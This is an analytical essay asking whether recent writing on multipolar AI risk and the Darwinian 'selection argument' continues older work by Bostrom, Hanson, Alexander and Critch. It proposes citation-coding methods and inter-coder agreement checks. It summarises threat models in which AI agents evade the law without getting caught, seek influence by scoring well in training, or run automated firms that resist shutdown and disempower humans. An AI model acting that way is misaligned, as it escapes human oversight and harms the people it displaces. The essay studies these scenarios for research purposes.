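# Continuity or reinvention in multipolar AI risk writing: what citations, forum posts and authors show

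## The selection argument and the dispute over when it returned

Multipolar AI risk is the danger that humans will lose control of the future to many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, run by competing firms and states, without any single system seizing power. The usual case for it is the selection argument, a Darwinian claim that competition among AIs, firms or states favours whatever spreads best, whether or not it serves human values.

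Versions of the selection argument were in print by the early 2000s, but the best-known statements date from 2023 and 2025. It is disputed whether the recent authors carried on the older line of work or reached similar conclusions on their own. Reference lists, counts of internet forum posts and the careers of the people involved all bear on the question.

### How selection works on firms and their AIs

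The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals differ from one another, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) applies these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. None of them depends on genes, and a population of AI agents could easily meet all three. Companies give their agents different goals and limits, developers build each version from the last one or imitate a rival's, and customers buy more of whatever works.

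Suppose that ten firms of equal size hand their purchasing, marketing and legal work to AI agents. Nine instruct their agents never to break the law, and the tenth instructs its agents not to get caught breaking it. (The two instructions come from Hendrycks; the numbers are illustrative.) The tenth firm has every option its rivals have and a few more, so it grows faster, say 20% a year against 10%. It starts with a tenth of the combined business and has about half after 25 years and nine-tenths after 50. Most of the business then runs on an instruction that nine of the ten firms rejected, even though no agent is hostile and no manager has changed their mind. The real process could be much faster, because firms that fall behind tend to copy the leader, and because the pace of selection depends on how many generations pass, and software generations may be very short.

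Selection by itself is neutral, however. If customers paid extra for lawful agents, the same arithmetic would favour the nine. The argument leads to a bad outcome only if restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage; if it doesn't, the shares in the example stay constant. Critics have questioned this premise. An AI that faithfully serves its owners can automate, trade and expand as hard as any rival and then hand over the proceeds, so it is not obvious why it should lose ground. Defenders reply that the safeguards are themselves a disadvantage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI systems decide, because the systems will eventually make better and faster decisions. Much therefore depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether law or public pressure can cancel it.

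The nine cautious firms lost only their share. They grew every year, and after half a century each was more than a hundred times its original size. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely while holding an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Two decades later, Kulveit and colleagues made much the same distinction between absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, and relative disempowerment, in which they may be comfortable but no longer steer the economy.

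### Many powers or one

In the more familiar account of AI catastrophe, a laboratory builds a system whose abilities leap ahead almost overnight, and the system escapes and takes control before anyone has built a rival. A multipolar scenario, by contrast, is a future in which no single AI or group controls the world. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this writing, defines the term in nearly the same way on its topic page *Multipolar Scenarios*, which refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the opposite case, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency need not be a machine or a tyrant; a democratic world republic would also count as a singleton.

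The two accounts call for different remedies. If one system is going to take over, nearly everything depends on its goals, so the task is to get them right. Under competition that is not enough, because, as Hendrycks argues, some developers may well succeed in building AIs that care about people, but others will then build less scrupulous ones and overtake them. A remedy has to act on the competition itself, for example through regulation or agreements among rivals. Bostrom went further in 2004, arguing that if evolutionary pressures do by default run against what people value, only a singleton could avert disaster in the long run, by deliberately changing which traits succeed. His remedy is thus the kind of concentration of power that the first account treats as the catastrophe, though he conceded a year later that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation at once.

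A text can discuss multipolar scenarios without making the selection argument, because a world of many AIs could also go wrong through war or failed bargaining. The LessWrong page lists posts about commitment and credibility between AIs alongside posts about Darwinian competition.

### Why the cut falls at 2022

Here, "the earlier line" means works published before 2022 that apply a selection argument, or a close relative of it, to advanced AI. The cutoff is chosen for convenience, since the two best-known restatements, by Hendrycks and by Kulveit and colleagues, fall clearly after it and roughly two decades of writing fall before it. Bostrom's 2004 chapter, a typical example of the earlier line, describes a world that ends "not with a bang but a whimper", as competition rewards minds that give up their leisure, their interests and perhaps consciousness.

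Some work near the cutoff is hard to classify. Andrew Critch, a researcher with a background in mathematics, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021, nine months before the cutoff. He tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single human or machine agent causing it. Anyone who thinks the revival began with Critch will want to date it earlier. Others will doubt that there was a revival, because they think the argument never went away.

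That last view, one side of the dispute, is that a small number of writers kept the argument going from the early 2000s onward and that only the size of its audience changed after 2022. Later works support this view by repeating distinctions found in earlier ones, such as the two senses of losing. The early texts were also easy to find. By May 2022 the wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, was recommending Bostrom's 2004 chapter in its entry on singletons.

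On the other reading, the new literature developed independently of the old one and happens to resemble it. The starting points differ. Bostrom's competitors in 2004 are largely uploads, human minds copied into computers, whereas Hendrycks starts from commercial AI agents, and Kulveit and colleagues from labour markets, culture and the state. Darwinian reasoning about things other than organisms is also familiar from economics and the study of how ideas spread. Someone who had never heard of Bostrom's chapter could apply that reasoning to news about AI and reach something very like the selection argument.

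The evidence so far does little to separate the two readings. Both predict a resemblance, and a recommendation on a wiki shows that a text was easy to find but not that a particular author had read it.

### Why independence matters

This history matters to more than historians because people also use it as evidence. Someone who finds the same conclusion in Bostrom, in Hendrycks and in Kulveit and colleagues may think three independent sources support it. Whether the sources are independent depends on how the later authors reached the conclusion.

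Suppose a careful author who thinks about competing AIs is twice as likely to endorse the selection argument if it is sound as if it is unsound. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that one such author endorses it should move to odds of two to one, or 67%. If three authors endorse it independently, the odds double three times, to eight to one, or 89%. If the second and third authors only repeated the first, the reader should still be at 67%.

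Actual cases tend to lie somewhere between. An author who read Bostrom, looked hard for a mistake and then agreed with him adds some evidence, though less than one who reached the argument independently. Even authors who have never read one another can make the same error, and stories about ruthless competitors driving out decent ones are easy to tell and believe. If a careful author would endorse the argument almost as readily when it was unsound, each endorsement might multiply the odds that it is sound by only 1.1. Ten fully independent authors would then move a reader from even odds to about 2.6 to one.

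Another difficulty is that researchers in the field share the same surroundings. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents named the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research. The post suggests that people in such a small field, with such centralised publication, might come to think alike. This conjecture is reasonable, and it means that two papers with no reference in common may still owe a good deal to the same conversations.

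Continuity is some evidence for an argument that has been in print for twenty years, but only if its opponents were reading it and so had that long to refute it. This doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. A reader who can judge directly whether restraint puts a competitor at a disadvantage should do so, and give less weight to how many authors have made the argument.

### Three forums and the missing journals

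Much of the discussion took place on three connected websites, the oldest of which is LessWrong. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began a group blog about human bias, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009. Activity sank so low in 2015 and 2016 that some declared the site dead, and a new team relaunched it in 2017. Hanson was also an early writer on competition in the far future. Bostrom's 2005 note refers to his 1998 model, in which rival space colonisers burn up common resources unless a singleton prevents it.

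The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which is for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the forum launched on 29 October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Only members can post directly, and everything they post also appears on LessWrong. The forum began with 50 to 100 members. Shortly before its third anniversary, its *Welcome & FAQ!* page listed several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

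The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them consider AI one of the most pressing problems, so the site has many posts about it, as well as posts on global poverty and animal welfare.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a survey of the field's output, collected 2,138 texts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, 707 manuscripts from the preprint server arXiv, and 23 books. Forum posts are usually shorter than papers, so the count exaggerates how much of the thinking happened there, but a search limited to papers would still miss most of the texts.

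Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned journal for alignment research, have tried to explain why so little of this work reached journals. Their first announcement, *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, describes work that deserves more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, often because it doesn't improve a score on an accepted benchmark. A follow-up on the journal's features and policies adds that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems, while forums are fast but give expert scrutiny to only a few popular pieces. The editors are promoting their own journal, but their description fits the selection argument fairly well, since the argument is conceptual, draws on biology, economics and politics, and has no benchmark to improve. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv have also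 turned away forum posts, in one case rejecting a post again after its author had reformatted it as a paper.

Some of the earlier work was printed, but in places where few AI researchers would have looked. Bostrom's 2004 chapter appeared in the anthology *Death and Anti-Death*, and his note on the singleton appeared in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*.

Influence is hard to trace because forum authors usually link to one another in the text and seldom add a reference list, and academic citation databases cover their posts poorly. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which used an AI model to survey the field's papers, reports finding no good systematic way to include posts. An early work could therefore have reached a later author through a forum thread without appearing in any reference list.

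## What to decide before counting: the rival hypotheses and the meaning of a date

A recent paper on competing AIs may leave out the earlier work because its author never came across it, or because the author read it and didn't credit it. Another paper may cite the earlier work in passing without drawing on it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to decide before counting what evidence would point to each. They also have to define the date of the revival, because several reasonable definitions give different years.

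### Four histories and a null hypothesis

Under the continuity hypothesis, later authors know the earlier work, cite it and build on it. A paper from 2023 or 2025 would, for instance, use a premise or distinction from Bostrom's 2004 chapter in its own argument. Forum posts on the subject would have appeared throughout the intervening years, and some of the early writers, or their students and colleagues, would be among the recent authors.

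Delayed recognition means that few people cite an old work for years and then many begin to. If new authors find the argument in the old work, citations to it rise before or along with restatements of the argument. If the restatements come first and somebody finds the old work afterwards, the new authors had reinvented the argument and the old work was credited late.

Independent reinvention and uncredited borrowing both result in a reference list with no early works in it. They differ in whether the later author knew about the earlier work. Only evidence about the author can show this, such as a comment they once left under a post about Bostrom.

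The null hypothesis is that the whole field grew and this topic kept its share. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched an open catalogue of scholarly works for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, the overlap between reference lists, and found that each cluster's share had stayed fairly similar since 2010, although governance shrank and pandemics jumped in 2020. A topic with a constant tenth of that output would have grown from about one document a year to more than fifteen, which would have looked like a revival to anyone following only that topic. These figures don't separate out work on the selection argument, and they include documents that mention catastrophic risk only in passing,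 but they show how much growth the null hypothesis can explain.

The null hypothesis challenges the claim that there was a revival, but it is compatible with any of the four histories. If a field grows fifteenfold, an old chapter cited by the same share of papers will collect fifteen times as many citations a year. So only a rise in the share of later papers that cite the chapter is evidence of delayed recognition.

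| Hypothesis | Reference lists | Forum counts | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Later works cite the earlier line where their own argument needs it | Posts appear steadily through the years between and link to earlier texts | Early writers, or their students and colleagues, are among the later authors |
| Delayed recognition | Citations per paper to an old work stay low for years, then climb | Few posts for years, then a jump, with links to the old work | Mostly newcomers who found the old work by reading |
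| Independent reinvention | No early works, or only ones that readers pointed out afterwards | New posts do not link to old ones, though commenters may | No sign that the author had met the earlier line |
| Uncredited borrowing | No early works | As for reinvention, but the author may have discussed an early text beforehand | Workplaces, events or conversations in common with early writers before the new work |
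| Null: growth at a constant share | Total citations to early works rise, but citations per paper do not | Posts on the topic rise in step with all AI risk posts | Newcomers arrive at the same rate as in the rest of the field |

The four histories can each be true of different works, so each later work has to be judged separately. One recent paper may continue the earlier line while another, published in the same month, reinvents it.

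### Merton on multiple discovery

People often make the same discovery separately, according to the sociologist Robert Merton, though reinvention may look like the least likely of the four hypotheses. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) calls such cases "multiples" and writes that the history of science records thousands of them. Some are almost simultaneous. In others, a scientist makes a discovery that somebody else, unknown to him, had made years before. Independent reinvention here would have to follow this second pattern.

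Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Both conditions plausibly held for the selection argument. The Darwinian reasoning was already familiar, and the spread of commercial chatbots after 2022 led many people to think about competing AI systems at the same time.

Writers kept rediscovering the idea of multiples, discoveries that more than one person makes independently, without taking it further. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases in 1922, and Merton names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the people who had noticed the pattern. Even published ideas can be reinvented because, as Merton puts it, the signal gets lost in the noise and somebody has to send it again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about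 his work, gives the example of Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again. It also quotes a bolder claim from Merton's 1961 paper, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". This is hard to test, because when only one person has made a discovery, it is always possible to claim that somebody else would have made it a little later.

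The share of discoveries that are multiples is unclear. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples closely, but a sample of only multiples cannot show how common they are among all discoveries. Merton also concedes that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed. His evidence is enough to treat reinvention as an ordinary explanation, but not enough to estimate its probability.

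In the same sample, 92% of the 36 multiples from before 1700 led to strenuous fights over who came first, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. So if early writers on AI competition have not complained about missing credit, that is weak evidence about whether anyone borrowed from them.

Merton also describes cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis numbered the tables in his 1956 textbook by the page on which they appeared. An economist wrote to him that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, where his predecessor had left it. He couldn't recall opening it, but he thought he might have noticed the numbering, forgotten it and later thought it up afresh. If so, the definitions used here would count it as uncredited borrowing,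 even though nobody was dishonest and Wallis himself could not tell whether it had happened.

### Which year is the year of the revival

The year of the first restatement after 2022 is the simplest date to find. It cannot be earlier than 2023, because the definition excludes everything before then, including Critch's post of March 2021.

A researcher may instead want the year of the first restatement that cites the earlier line, which is the first visible link between the old and new literatures. If the later work continued the earlier line, this should be the same year as the first restatement of any kind, or close to it. If the later work reinvented the idea independently, the first citing restatement comes later or never.

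The first year of sustained attention marks when the argument gained a regular following. Identifying it requires a threshold, such as at least 15 texts a year for two years running. The fourth date is the first year in which the topic's share of all AI risk writing rises. It is the only one of the four that the null hypothesis rules out, so anyone who claims that the topic did more than grow with its field has to find such a year.

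Some invented figures show how far these dates can diverge. Suppose that the record looks like this:

| Year | All AI risk texts | Texts making the selection argument | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 2023 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 2024 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Suppose also that the first restatement appears in 2023, but no restatement cites the earlier line until 2025. The date is then 2023 if we go by the first restatement, 2024 if we go by sustained attention, and 2025 if we go by either the first restatement that cites the earlier line or the rise in share. Lowering the threshold for sustained attention from 15 texts to 10 moves the 2024 date back to 2023.

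A researcher who chose the definition or the threshold after seeing the table could pick any of the three years. Fixing both in advance and then reporting all four dates is safer. The rule for a rise in share also has to allow for chance. If the share stayed at 2%, about 20 of the 1,000 texts from 2025 would make the argument, and chance alone would seldom push that number above 30, so 40 is a real rise. In 2022, however, nine texts instead of six would have raised the share to 3%, and that difference could easily have been due to chance.

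### What a citation does in the text

A citation's role is its function in the citing text's argument. A coder assigns one of four values to each pair of an early work and a later work. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Role | Rule | How a later paper might treat Bostrom's 2004 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Built on | The later argument takes a step from the early work and would have a gap without it | The paper credits his distinction between dying out and shrinking to a tiny share, and reasons from it |
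| Contrast | The later work disputes the early one or explains how its own claim differs | The paper rejects a singleton as the remedy and proposes treaties |
| Background | The later work mentions the early one as context or precedent, and its argument survives without the citation | The chapter is one of six references after a remark that others have had similar worries |
| Absent | A search of the text, notes, links and reference list finds nothing | The paper cites only a later book that restates the chapter |

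The last example is a citation through a successor. The coder marks the chapter as absent, adds a note, and codes the later book separately. A link in a forum post counts as a citation, and a reference-list entry that the text never mentions counts as background. If a later work cites an early one several times, the coder records only the most substantial role: "built on" ranks first, then "contrast", then "background".

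Some citations both use a work and argue with it. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) therefore ask separately what purpose each citation serves and whether it is essential for understanding the new contribution or only positions it among other work. They coded nearly 2,000 citations from research on language processing. Almost all citations to methods or data that a paper used were essential, and no background citations were, but comparisons and contrasts split 23% to 77%. Here, a contrast that also supplies a step in the argument therefore counts as "built on".

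Coders should read the whole paragraph around a citation. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of a paper that introduces a dataset linking German nouns to ImageNet, an image collection, and then describes ImageNet in a sentence with a citation. That sentence looks like background on its own, but the one before it shows that the new dataset depends on ImageNet.

Background citations are the most common kind and the weakest evidence of continuity. They made up 52% of the sample that Jurgens and colleagues coded, while citations that extended the earlier work made up about 1%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, sorted the citations in 1,746 conference papers from 2025 into 60% that merely mention a work, 21% that support the citing paper's claims or approach and 19% that contrast with it. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable because classification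 schemes vary, and *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of such studies, warns against comparing results across schemes. The citation database Web of Science, for example, uses five categories, according to *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025). Papers about language processing also have datasets and software to borrow, which arguments about AI competition mostly lack.

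Citations in recent texts are also harder to interpret, because the writers may have drafted them with AI. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from the papers they studied and had six language models fill the gaps. The models cited older and more popular works than the human authors had, and all six used citations for contrast less often. So a 2026 paper's reference to a famous early book is somewhat weaker evidence that its authors had read the book than the same reference would have been in 2015.

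### Checking one coder against another

Coders must judge whether an argument would have a gap without a citation, so two people should code every pair separately and then compare results. The percentage of pairs on which they agree is the simplest comparison, but it can mislead. *Measurement in Health and Disease* points out that two coders who each put 80% of items into the same one of two categories at random will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The percentage is especially likely to mislead here because most early works will be absent from most later ones.

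Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of pairs on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. To find Pₑ, the researcher multiplies the two coders' shares for each category and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 if the coders agree on everything and 0 if they do no better than chance.

Suppose two coders compare each of ten early works with each of ten later ones, making 100 pairs. Each coder marks 80 pairs as having no citation, 10 as background, 5 as contrast and 5 as built on. They agree on all 80 absences and on how to classify 12 of the 20 citations, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.655. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), about 0.77.

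The overall kappa looks respectable because nearly all of the agreement is about which works are missing, which anyone can establish with a text search. Coders have to use judgment only when they assign roles to citations, so kappa for the citations needs reporting separately. For those 20 citations, Pₒ is 0.60, Pₑ is 0.375 and kappa is only 0.36.

*A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* describes a common convention in content analysis, which treats a kappa above 0.8 as good agreement and one between 0.68 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Coders of citations often fall short of this standard. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), trained annotators classified about 1,000 citations by purpose and reached 0.596 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Using AI models as coders does not solve the problem. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD)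 for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), eleven models sorted citations by intent, and their agreement on the same measure was 0.681 with one prompt and 0.568 with another.

With agreement at that level, a finding that depends on whether one or two citations are contrast or background is not very reliable, but a finding that ten later works omit an early text is much more so. The coders can discuss their disagreements and agree on a final list, as Jurgens and colleagues had their annotators do, but they should report the kappa from before the discussion.

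### Degrees of continuity

Continuity and rupture may be better described as two ends of a scale. A paper that mentions Bostrom once and a paper that reworks his whole argument both have a link to him, but calling both continuous hides how much more the second draws on his work.

The coding scheme can accommodate this with a score of 0 for absent, 1 for background, 2 for contrast and 3 for built on. Liu and colleagues also order their categories, but from contrast through mention to support, because they are measuring how favourable a citation is. For measuring continuity, it makes sense to rank contrast above background, because an author who argues against a text has probably read it, while one who lists it among six others may not have.

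Suppose two papers are scored on their use of the same ten early works, with 1 point for citing a work as background and 3 for building on it. The first paper cites six as background, while the second builds on two and omits the other eight. Both score 6 out of a possible 30, though most people would say the second has much more continuity with the earlier line of work. Each total should therefore appear beside the paper's highest score for any single work, which is 1 for the first paper and 3 for the second. The weights are also arbitrary. If building on a work earned 6 points, the second paper would score twice as much as the first. An argument shouldn't rely much on a ranking that changes with every reasonable set of weights.

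The score measures only the links that authors chose to show. Someone who had never heard of Bostrom and someone who had studied him closely without citing him would both score 0. The distinction between reinvention and borrowing therefore still holds despite the objection, but other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

Once the roles are ordered, agreement between coders can be measured with weighted kappa, which counts a confusion between neighbouring roles as less serious than one between distant roles. *Assessing human–nature connection* used it for the ranked items when two assessors tested a tool for rating wetlands. Suppose six of the eight disagreements in the illustration above were between neighbouring roles and two were between "background" and "built on". If the larger errors count double, kappa for the 20 citations rises from 0.36 to 0.43, which is still low.

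## The works before 2022 and how to choose them

Coders find only the early works they look for, so the choice of list partly decides the result. A list of everything ever written about competition and AI would make nearly every recent paper look like a continuation, since nearly every one would cite something on it, while a list with only Bostrom's 2004 chapter would make most look like a break with the past. Keeping two lists and reporting both results is safer. The strict list holds works that make the selection argument about advanced AI, and the broad list adds closely related works.

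Uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, count as advanced AI here. Early writers often expected uploads to arrive before anyone could program a mind from scratch, and an upload that its owner can copy and edit competes in much the same way as a program.

### Two tests for selection

Texts on this subject tend to describe several dangers together, and a reader who expects selection will find it in most of them. Two thought experiments help the reader check whether selection, or competition of any kind, causes the change a text predicts. In the frozen-shares test, the reader imagines that every firm, state and AI keeps its present share of the world's resources whatever it does. If the predicted change would still happen, selection isn't the cause. In the monopoly test, the reader imagines that one developer has no rivals. If the change would still happen, competition of any kind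 isn't the cause.

In the earlier example, one of the ten firms tells its agents not to get caught breaking the law. If each firm's share of the business is frozen, that firm never has more than a tenth of it, and the other nine carry on as before. If there is only one firm, the outcome depends on what that firm prefers. The bad result no longer follows in either case, as we should expect if selection was producing it.

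A work belongs on the strict list if its predicted change disappears under both tests and its author works out the argument instead of mentioning it in passing. Doubtful cases go on the broad list.

### Hanson and Bostrom

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) asks what would follow if uploading arrived before human-level AI. Copying a mind would be fast and cheap, so Darwinian evolution could again powerfully influence human values. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. They would multiply quickly, and wages would fall. Hanson does not present this as a catastrophe, because total wealth should rise and everyone could be better off. The paper still goes on the strict list because it makes a selection argument, which is a claim about what spreads, regardless of whether the result is bad.

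Four years later, Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Nobody knows what advanced civilisations will want, which makes it hard to predict how they will colonise the galaxy, so Hanson asked which colonists would be at the frontier. Announcing the paper on a mailing list in March 1998, he explained that, without enforceable property rights in unclaimed star systems, only colonists who kept up the highest sustainable average speed would stay near the leading edge. One can therefore work out their strategies without knowing their preferences. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

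Both papers rely on selection, but neither is mainly about AI, so on a literal reading they fall outside the earlier line of work. The broad list still includes them because an author who cites either one has encountered the argument.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) was the first work to set out the selection argument step by step for machine minds. It sorts disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Whimpers are the slow ones. Bostrom thought two of them had significant probability. One was hostile aliens, which he thought later generations could worry about. The other was the erosion of human values by evolution, which he called a weighty concern for long-term strategy.

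In an appendix, Bostrom sets out the evolutionary whimper in eleven steps. Human evolution seems to have stopped only because generations take at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly and alter themselves in anticipation of competition. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", his word for activities that are worthwhile but less than fully productive, would fall behind those that did not. He concedes that play evolved in primates, but presumably because it was useful. The useful activities of the future may be ones that nobody today would value, and they may not involve consciousness.

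If property rights are enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own and only their share of total wealth shrinks; otherwise they die out. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then grow more slowly than societies without the tax. Suppose, for illustration, that hobbyists' wealth grows by 8% a year and other people's by 10%. Taxing away a fifth of the faster group's growth brings both to 8% and keeps their shares constant. But a neighbouring society without the tax still grows by 10% a year, so from an equal start it will be about six times as wealthy after a century. Bostrom concluded that protecting the hobbyists might require a singleton. He described the whole argument as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof.

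The appendix to the 2002 article outlines "The Future of Human Evolution", which the reference list gives as a 2001 working paper. The article and the 2004 chapter are therefore two versions of one argument that was already circulating in 2001. They should count as two entries in a search of reference lists but as only one independent source.

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers wages and population in a world where digital workers are cheap to copy, and warns again that evolution need not lead to anything valuable. The chapter belongs on the strict list, but coders should count a match only if the later text cites that chapter or uses the book in a passage about competition. Most of the book concerns a single system that takes over, and most readers remember it for that, so a citation of the book alone is no evidence that an author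 knows chapter 11.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes at length the kind of economy he sketched in his 1994 paper. Employers copy the most productive uploads, called "ems" (short for "emulations"), so copies of a small number of people make up most of the population, and wages fall to near the cost of running an em. Selection determines which minds become most common, so the book goes on the strict list even though Hanson wrote it more as a forecast than as a warning.

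### Alexander's two essays

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, brought the argument to a wider audience with *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He asks why systems that everybody hates persist, and calls the cause Moloch, after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. Many of his examples are about incentives, but some depend only on selection. For example, on an island where food has run short, rats that give up art leave more offspring than rats that don't, until none of the rats make art.

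Alexander's essay goes on the strict list because it discusses AI directly. Alexander quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and concludes that only a superintelligence with human values could stop competition from eroding those values. Critch is therefore mistaken when he says, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that the essay does not directly mention AI.

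*Ascended Economy* (2016) is harder to place, but it goes on the broad list. As Critch summarises it, Alexander imagined a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard our values. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger included the idea in a 2018 classification of AI risks and described such an economy as one that market forces create. Market forces can mean selection, or they can mean that each owner replaces staff to save money. If shares were frozen, owners would still want to save money, so much of the economy might automate anyway.

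### Selection in training and structure without selection

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two scenarios, neither of which passes both tests. In one, people train AIs on goals that are easy to measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and gradually lose influence as the AIs pursue the measure instead of what people wanted. Competition helps explain why anybody deploys such systems despite warnings, but a government with no rivals could make the same mistake.

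Christiano's other story does involve a kind of selection. Training repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the changes that raise its score. People give more responsibility to systems that score well, so a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, and training may produce such systems by accident. Once they are capable enough, they fail together and people permanently lose control. Lewontin's three conditions hold, at least loosely: versions differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and training keeps some and discards others.

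However, all of this happens inside one developer's computers. A monopolist would face the same danger, and freezing every firm's share would not remove it. The selection argument is about competition among AIs, firms or states, so this story belongs on the broad list. A coder could reasonably move it to the strict list, because once the influence-seekers are in use, they would presumably gain ground on systems that don't seek influence, which is selection in the ordinary sense. But the coder should then also move every text about accidental goals in training, and the strict list would no longer be specifically about competition.

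*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, presents the opposite difficulty. It introduced structural risk, which arises from the situation a technology creates and not simply from an accident or deliberate misuse. One of Critch's stories illustrates it. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically with overwhelming force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Better software would have helped, but so would less distrust between the countries. The danger disappears under the monopoly test, since a single country has nobody to fight, but remains under the frozen-shares test, since the war can begin without either country growing, shrinking or being replaced. The article goes on the broad list because the risk it describes requires competition but involves no selection.

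Dafoe came closer to selection in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), where he discusses how competition can erode values when actors have to trade them for performance, as one concern within a general case for working on governance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES (2020), is a research agenda by Critch and David Krueger. According to Critch, it discusses unemployment from automation as a slippery slope towards extinction from automation, but this is one item in a long list of risks. Both works go on the broad list.

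*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, goes on neither list. In the paper, teams skimp on safety in order to build AI first, and the danger is that the winner's system is unsafe. Nothing spreads through a population, because the race ends when one team wins, and what follows is the familiar disaster caused by a single system. The argument still looks like a selection argument under the frozen-shares test, since the teams would have little to race for if shares were frozen.

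### Critch's production web

Critch's post of March 2021 is the last work on the strict list and the closest in subject to the papers that came after 2022. In it, a "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues when somebody disturbs a participant and doesn't depend on who plays which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the people at the front can change places with those at the back.

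The main story, the production web, starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that let it run their affairs outpace those that don't, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. Largely automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade among themselves until together they need nothing from outside. They replace their remaining workers and pay them off generously. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show the harm to consumers that an antitrust case requires. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended to shut down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

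Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. The stricter countries must then follow or lose importance. In a faster version, automated trading organisations cover the Earth with factories by the second year. Humanity dies out in every version, and Critch infers that aligning or shutting down a particular company would not be enough. He recommends both making the agents care more about people and reducing the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

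The production web passes both tests. If a company could keep its customers under human managers, it would not need to automate, and companies would not push one another to do so. Critch mostly writes about "competitive pressure" and "control loops". He doesn't mention pressures "selecting for agents" that produce faster until just before his conclusion, so a keyword search for evolution or natural selection could easily miss the post.

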